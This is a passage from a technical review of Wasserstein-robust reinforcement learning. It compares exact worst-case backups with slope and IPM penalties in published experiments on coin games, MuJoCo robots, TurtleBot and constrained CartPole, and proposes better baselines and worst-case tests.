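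Irrelevant coordinates also slow down learning. If the next state varies in ten coordinates but $V$ depends on only two, the $W_1$ radius for the full law shrinks like $n^{-1/10}$. A distance that ignores the other eight improves the rate to $n^{-1/2}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The adversary can then change those eight coordinates without increasing the distance, which is harmless as long as $V$ ignores them. But a coordinate that doesn't affect the reward now may affect it later. For example, a robot's velocity may not enter the current reward, but it determines the next position, so after one more backup the value function depends on velocity too.

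## Learning algorithms and what their experiments show

Every algorithm for a robust problem must handle the infimum in the backup. Some methods compute it, usually through the inf-convolution dual, and researchers can compare their output with exact solutions on small problems. Other methods subtract a penalty instead, and researchers test them on simulated robots. The exact robust policy is unknown in these simulations, so the tests compare returns after a change in the robot's physics.

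### Computing the worst case in finite models

When a program can list the states, solving the inner problem exactly is the main computational burden of a robust backup. Hafsi and colleagues point to two earlier attempts to reduce this burden under Wasserstein uncertainty. Grand-Clément and Kroer (2021) developed first-order methods, which take many quick gradient-type steps instead of solving each problem exactly, and Yu and coauthors (2023) sped up the Bellman update itself.

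Neufeld and Sester brought the dual to Q-learning, which learns from one sampled transition at a time. Q-learning stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action in each state and adjusts it after every transition. For a $W_1$ ball, a dual update with multiplier $\lambda$ and step size $\alpha$ has the form

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\big(V^\lambda(s')-\lambda\delta\big)-Q(s,a)\Big],$$

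where $V(s)=\max_aQ(s,a)$ and $s'$ comes from the nominal law.

The update is correct on average only if $\lambda$ is optimal for the nominal law as a whole. In the three-state example with $V=(0,1,3)$ and $\delta=0.2$, the best multiplier is 2. For sampled states 0, 1 and 2, $V^\lambda(s')-\lambda\delta$ is then $-0.4$, 0.6 and 2.6, and its average under $(0.2,0.5,0.3)$ is 1.0, the exact worst-case value. If the program instead used the best multiplier for each sample, the three values would be 0, 0.8 and 2.6, with an average of 1.18. The program therefore needs one multiplier for each state-action pair, and it needs many samples or a known nominal law to find it. Hafsi and colleagues note that the method of Neufeld and Sester is also limited to tables and deterministic policies.

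### A policy gradient with the exact backup

Hafsi and colleagues turn their gradient formula into a program for policies with adjustable parameters $\theta$. It works backwards from the last period, and in each period it does the following for a sampled state and action:

1. Draw $N$ next states from the nominal simulator.
2. For each multiplier on a grid, find the destination of each sampled next state that gives the lowest sum of reward, next value and transport charge. Average these sums, subtract $\lambda\delta^p$, and keep the multiplier with the highest result. This result, $\hat G$, estimates the worst-case value of the action.
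3. Fit this period's value network to $\hat G$.
4. Take a second network, $U$, which estimates how later values respond to $\theta$. Evaluate it at the destinations from step 2 and average.
5. Add $\hat G\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ to that average, and fit this period's $U$ to the sum.

Once it reaches the first period, the program moves $\theta$ in the direction of the average $U$ over starting states.

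The grid in step 2 can be coarse, since the greedy policy was the same at every resolution. An iteration took 4.0 milliseconds with 5 multipliers and 44.2 milliseconds with 200. The coarse grid reduced the computed objective from 0.155 to 0.103, as expected, because a poor multiplier still gives a valid lower bound. Step 4 is a bigger obstacle to large problems, because $U$ needs one output for every policy parameter, and a simulated robot's policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 5,000 parameters.

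Hafsi and colleagues compared the program with exact robust dynamic programming on two small problems, with ten runs each. The first is Neufeld and Sester's game of betting on whether the next toss of ten coins will show more or fewer heads, in a version where a tie also loses the stake. At radii of 0.5, 1 and 2, the learned policy chose the exact robust action in every state and period. The second is an inventory problem with room for ten units, where the actions also matched at radii of 0.5 and 1, but 7% differed at a radius of 2.

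The table compares the exact worst case with the simple penalty in the coin game for $\delta=0.5$. It shows the average gain from betting on more heads in the last period, when only the current bet counts. Declining to bet earns 0.

| Heads showing | Nominal gain | Exact worst case | Simple penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.631 | −0.002 |
| 1 | 0.979 | 0.508 | −0.021 |
| 2 | 0.891 | 0.273 | −0.109 |
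| 3 | 0.656 | −0.049 | −0.344 |

The learned policy bets with up to two heads showing and declines with three, which is optimal under the exact worst case. With the simple penalty, no bet is worth taking. One extra head can turn a loss of 1 into a win of 1, so the payoff has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and the penalty deducts 1 from an expected gain that is always below 1. The adversary cannot lower the expected gain that much, because few winning outcomes are one head away from a losing one.

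Hafsi and colleagues then changed the bias of the coins and simulated 100,000 rounds for each policy. Policies with a larger radius earned less near the assumed bias but held up better far from it. Each radius corresponds to a range of biases, because the $W_1$ distance between the distributions of the number of heads for two biases is ten times the difference in bias. A radius of 1 around a fair coin therefore covers every bias from 0.4 to 0.6.

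The guarantee can also lead the robust policy to decline bets that are profitable on average. With two heads showing and a true bias of 0.4, betting on more heads earns 0.67 on average. The robust policy with radius 1 declines this bet because its average would be $-0.07$ under the worst distribution in the ball. That distribution moves nearly half of the probability onto exactly two heads, which no coin could produce, whatever its bias. If only the bias is uncertain, the ball contains many irrelevant distributions.

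One of their ablations does not isolate the effect of the adversary's response. They removed the average of $U$ from step 5 and found that the greedy actions in the coin game then differed from the exact ones 62 to 64% of the time. They conclude that the program needs this term to correct for the adversary's response. But an ordinary policy gradient also needs the term, since it carries all the information about later periods back to the first. Without it, the program as written trains only the first of the ten periods, and guessing among three actions in the other nine would alone give a mismatch of 60%. A better baseline would keep the term but evaluate $U$ at the sampled next states instead of the adversary's destinations.

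### Penalising the slope at each next state

Before this work, most experiments with large state spaces used penalties. Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, start from an adversary who moves each next state to the lowest value nearby. This is the $W_\infty$ backup. They measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate, so the adversary can move every coordinate by up to $\delta$ at once. From a next state $z$, it lowers the value most by moving each coordinate a distance $\delta$ against the sign of its slope, so to first order the absolute slopes add up:

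$$\inf_{\|y-z\|_\infty\le\delta}V(y)\ \approx\ V(z)-\delta\,\|\nabla V(z)\|_1.$$

This is the local-slope penalty for $p=\infty$, and it replaces the search over next states with one gradient calculation.

Around a deterministic transition, this adversary is generally weaker than one with a $W_1$ ball of the same radius, because the $W_1$ adversary can also move the next state a long way with small probability. The two are equally strong if $V$ is convex, because always moving to the average landing point then does at least as much damage as randomising. Kuang and colleagues also rely on convexity when they motivate their method from the Wasserstein dual, and they acknowledge that value functions are generally not convex.

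They add the penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping its actions random. The critic subtracts the penalty from the value of the next state, and the actor subtracts it from the value it tries to maximise. Here $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions that the policy takes in $s$, so its slope depends partly on how abruptly the policy changes its action when the state changes. The actor can therefore reduce the penalty by changing its actions more gradually, which means the penalty directly affects actions, unlike a uniform penalty.

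Kuang and colleagues used four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: balancing a double pendulum, and moving forward with the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the HalfCheetah. They did five training runs per task and chose $\delta=0.005$ by a search on Hopper. They had rescaled each coordinate by its standard deviation, so the adversary could move it by up to half a percent of that deviation. They then changed the robot's mass and friction and averaged the results over 160 episodes for each setting.

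According to their plots, the penalised version kept more of its return than plain SAC as the physics changed, and the two did almost equally well in the original simulator. The double pendulum was an exception: both methods had similar distributions of returns under random changes in mass and friction, because only extreme changes hurt either one. The penalised version also did better in most tasks than a method that trains an adversary to take over some of the robot's actions. Computing the gradient increased training time by about 32%. Results were similar for radii between 0.001 and 0.005, but radii of 0.01 or more could produce poor policies.

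Kuang and colleagues also compared the penalised policy with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training. They randomised either mass or friction and then tested the policy on changes in the other. The randomised policies did badly in this test, while the penalised policy coped with changes in both parameters. This supports using the penalty when the designer does not know what will change, but it does not show which method is better when the designer can vary both parameters in training.

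The two versions of SAC share all other settings, so the penalty probably caused the difference in results, although chance could also explain it with only five training runs per task. Kuang and colleagues also removed the penalty from the critic and the actor separately, and found that it contributes in both. The experiments don't show whether the worst-case direction matters. Random noise of the same size on each next state, or an ordinary penalty on abrupt changes of action, would also encourage smooth behaviour, but the baselines included neither. A 2025 method for fitting language models to human preferences uses the same kind of gradient penalty, although that problem has no Bellman recursion.

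### Penalties in the robust natural actor-critic

Zhou and colleagues prove convergence rates for their actor-critic method with linear features. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value, apart from approximation error, the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples if the actor's step sizes grow geometrically, and $1/\varepsilon^3$ if they stay constant. For more general policies, the order is $1/\varepsilon^4$. Their experiments use neural networks instead of linear features. The actor uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy, and the main baseline is plain PPO with the same settings.

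Both uncertainty sets were tested on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with three million training steps and 30 seeded runs. After training, a joint was stiffened in Hopper and Walker2d, and the range of the rear actuators was limited in HalfCheetah.

Double sampling needs random transitions, so for this set they added noise of up to ±0.005 to the robot's actions. With their radius of $1/6$, the backup gives a weight of $2/3$ to the worse of two sampled next states and $1/3$ to the better one, which amounts to another penalty on local slopes. For a robot with one actuator, two noise draws differ by 0.0033 on average, so the average penalty is about 0.00056 times the slope of the value with respect to the action noise. This penalty is small but differs between actions. The resulting policies got slightly less reward than PPO in the original simulator, but their reward fell much less as the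 physics changed.

The experiments with the IPM set, whose penalty is proportional to the norm of the critic's parameters, used deterministic transitions and a radius of 0.00001. Returns again fell more slowly than PPO's as the physics changed, but this time the policies also did as well as PPO in the original simulator, and sometimes better. Zhou and colleagues attribute this last result to regularising the network's parameters, which they believe can improve training.

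On Hopper, the SAC baseline held up about as well as the robust methods when gravity changed, although it was not designed for model error. It did worse when the leg joint stiffened. Another baseline, a version of PPO trained on a mixture of four simulators, one of them with a slightly stiffer leg, was weaker in the original simulator but fairly robust to further stiffening.

On HalfCheetah, SAC earned more than 14,000 in the original simulator, while every PPO-based method earned less than 3,000. Zhou and colleagues left SAC out of the HalfCheetah plots because of this difference in scale. Their comparison with PPO is still fair, but the plots don't show whether robust PPO ever overtakes SAC, which would matter to someone choosing a controller.

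### The TurtleBot test

The largest differences come from the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that has to drive to a target up to two metres away. It moves forward at a fixed 15 cm per second, and the policy controls only its turning. Zhou and colleagues trained in a simulator and then added noise between 1 and 1.5 to every steering command, on a scale from $-2$ to 2. The table gives the share of trips that reached the target.

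| Method | Double-sampling comparison | IPM comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Robust actor-critic | 100% | 100% |
| PPO trained with extra action noise | 67.5% | 13% |
| PPO with randomised dynamics | 9% | 2% |
| PPO | 0% | 0% |

They also filmed the physical robot under a disturbance, and it reached the target with the robust policies but failed with PPO. The trajectories they plot come from the simulator.

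The disturbance in this test is a steady pull to one side. To drive straight, the robot must command about $-1.25$ against it. The robust policies clearly can do this, but the result is weak evidence about the uncertainty set, since a pull of this size has no evident connection with a radius of 0.00001. The training procedure also saved the fastest policy from 400 epochs. If each row reports a single saved policy, the percentages show how much trips vary but not how much results would vary if training were repeated.

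### What could explain the gains

The theory offers an explanation for the gains from double sampling, because its penalty varies between actions. The IPM penalty lowers all values equally, so it cannot change the policy at the fixed point, and the theory does not explain the gains from using it.

The penalty is also very small. Hopper's critic has about 5,000 parameters. For their norm to reach 100, a typical parameter would need a magnitude of about 1.4, which is large for such a network. Even then, the penalty would lower each target by 0.001 and, at $\gamma=0.99$, all values by about 0.1. If the norm plays the role of the gauge, 0.1 is also the most that any law in the ball could lower the value. Zhou and colleagues rescale rewards, which is commonly done to give discounted returns a standard deviation of about 1. On that scale, a loss of 0.1 would be modest. The changes in physics lower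 PPO's returns by far more, which suggests that these changes lie well outside the ball.

The norm enters the training targets only as a fixed offset, so nothing directly shrinks the critic's weights. This weakens the obvious alternative explanation, ordinary weight regularisation. Shrinking a network's weights tends to make its output smoother, and a smoother critic could produce a steadier policy. Zhou and colleagues believe that regularisation helps training, and they may still be right, but only if the offset changes the path of training indirectly.

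Early endings seem unlikely to explain the gain in robustness. An episode on Hopper or Walker2d ends when the robot falls, and a penalty that stops at a fall makes falling slightly more attractive, which would tend to reduce robustness. The robust version also did better on HalfCheetah, where falling does not end an episode.

Chance and tuning could also contribute. The reported experiments use a single IPM radius, and the shaded bands in the plots show the standard deviation across 30 independent runs. The standard error of the average would be about a fifth as large, so chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps as wide as the bands.

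Three extra versions of PPO would separate most of these explanations:

- **A fixed offset.** Subtract 0.001 from every target, without computing any norm. If robustness improves as much, the weights have nothing to do with it.
- **Weight decay on the critic.** If this matches the robust version, ordinary regularisation is enough.
- **A gradient penalty or double sampling with the same networks.** If only these improve robustness, the gain depends on a penalty that varies between actions.

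Zhou and colleagues do not include the first two in their main or additional experiments. Without them, the results show that the program as a whole can outperform PPO under changed physics, but not that the IPM set is responsible.

### Constraints give a uniform penalty an effect

Later work applied the IPM penalty to problems with a safety limit. A robust constrained MDP asks for the best worst-case reward among policies whose worst-case cost stays below a limit. The usual method for handling constraints subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjusts the multiple. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves, using an example with two states and two actions, that the theory behind this method can fail when the model is uncertain. The paper therefore works on the constrained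 problem directly, and it lists IPM sets among those for which robust values take little computation.

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, also avoid the multiplier. If $J_0$ is the worst-case cost to be minimised, and $J_1$ is another worst-case cost with limit $b$, they minimise

$$\max\{J_0/\lambda,\ J_1-b\}$$

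with a large constant $\lambda$. When the policy breaks the limit by a clear margin, the second term is larger and the program works on safety. Otherwise it works on the main objective. For finite models, they prove that a number of iterations of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ gives a policy that respects the limit and is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, provided that the best policy stays below the limit by a known margin. The proof does not cover neural networks, and their experiments on finite models use Kullback-Leibler sets.

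One experiment tested the IPM penalty on CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. After training, noise was added to each next state. The limit on cost was 200.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic without robustness | 495.2 | 294.6 |
| Robust actor-critic | 494.8 | 177.8 |
| Robust actor-critic with natural gradient | 495.0 | 198.0 |
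| Robust version of CRPO | 488.1 | 213.5 |
| Binary-search method | 114.8 | 53.8 |

CRPO, an earlier algorithm, improves the reward when the policy's cost is within the limit and lowers the cost otherwise. The binary-search method also stays under the limit, but only because the pole it is balancing soon falls. The penalty takes almost no time to compute. The robust actor-critic took 5,976 seconds, compared with 6,816 for the non-robust one.

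In this setting the shift result helps to explain the gain. Costs are losses, so the penalty raises the estimated cost of every state by the same amount $m$. This does not change which of two actions has the lower estimated cost, but it does change whether a policy meets a fixed limit. Requiring an estimated cost of at most 200 is the same as requiring a nominal cost of at most $200-m$. In the linear version of the backup, $m=\delta\|w\|/(1-\gamma)$, where $\delta$ is the radius and $w$ is the weight vector without the bias. For example, if $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.04$ and $\|w\|=10$, then $m=40$. The penalty acts as a safety margin, which is wider for policies whose costs vary more between states.

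The natural baseline is therefore the non-robust algorithm with a lower limit, such as 160, but Ganguly and colleagues test it only at the original limit. If it reached the same reward and cost with the lower limit, the IPM would be one way of setting the margin, and its benefit would be finding a sensible margin without trial and error. A margin also doesn't guarantee that the limit is met, since the robust version of CRPO trained with the penalty too and still exceeded it.

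The paper also leaves some doubt about what the program computed. In one place the penalty covers all the network's parameters except the last bias, and in another only the last layer. The noise on each coordinate ranges from 0 to 0.1 in one description and from 0 to 0.04 in another. The test used one simple task, with one average per method, so it would need repeating before anyone relied on the size of the effect.

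### Testing against the worst case itself

Noise on the next state is closer to the theory than a change in mass or stiffness, because a transition law in a Wasserstein ball is exactly a nominal law with displaced next states. For deterministic simulators, only the distance between next states matters, so researchers could also check whether a change in physics lies inside the ball. They could put the original and altered simulators in the same state, apply the same action and measure the distance between the resulting states. If that distance stays below the radius in every state the policy visits, the robust guarantee applies to the altered robot. None of the robot experiments above reports this measurement.

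A more demanding test would move the robot after every step by the full radius of the uncertainty ball, in the direction that lowers its value most. Zhou and colleagues note that MuJoCo programs can set the simulator to any state, which double sampling requires, and a tester could use the same feature for this attack. For the method of Kuang and colleagues, the attack would shift each coordinate by 0.005 standard deviations in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate. Each policy should face an adversary built from a critic trained for that policy, since a poor critic would weaken the attack and make the policy look more robust than it is. If a penalised policy beat SAC under altered mass but not under this attack, its advantage would have to come from something other than protection against the worst case in its own ball.
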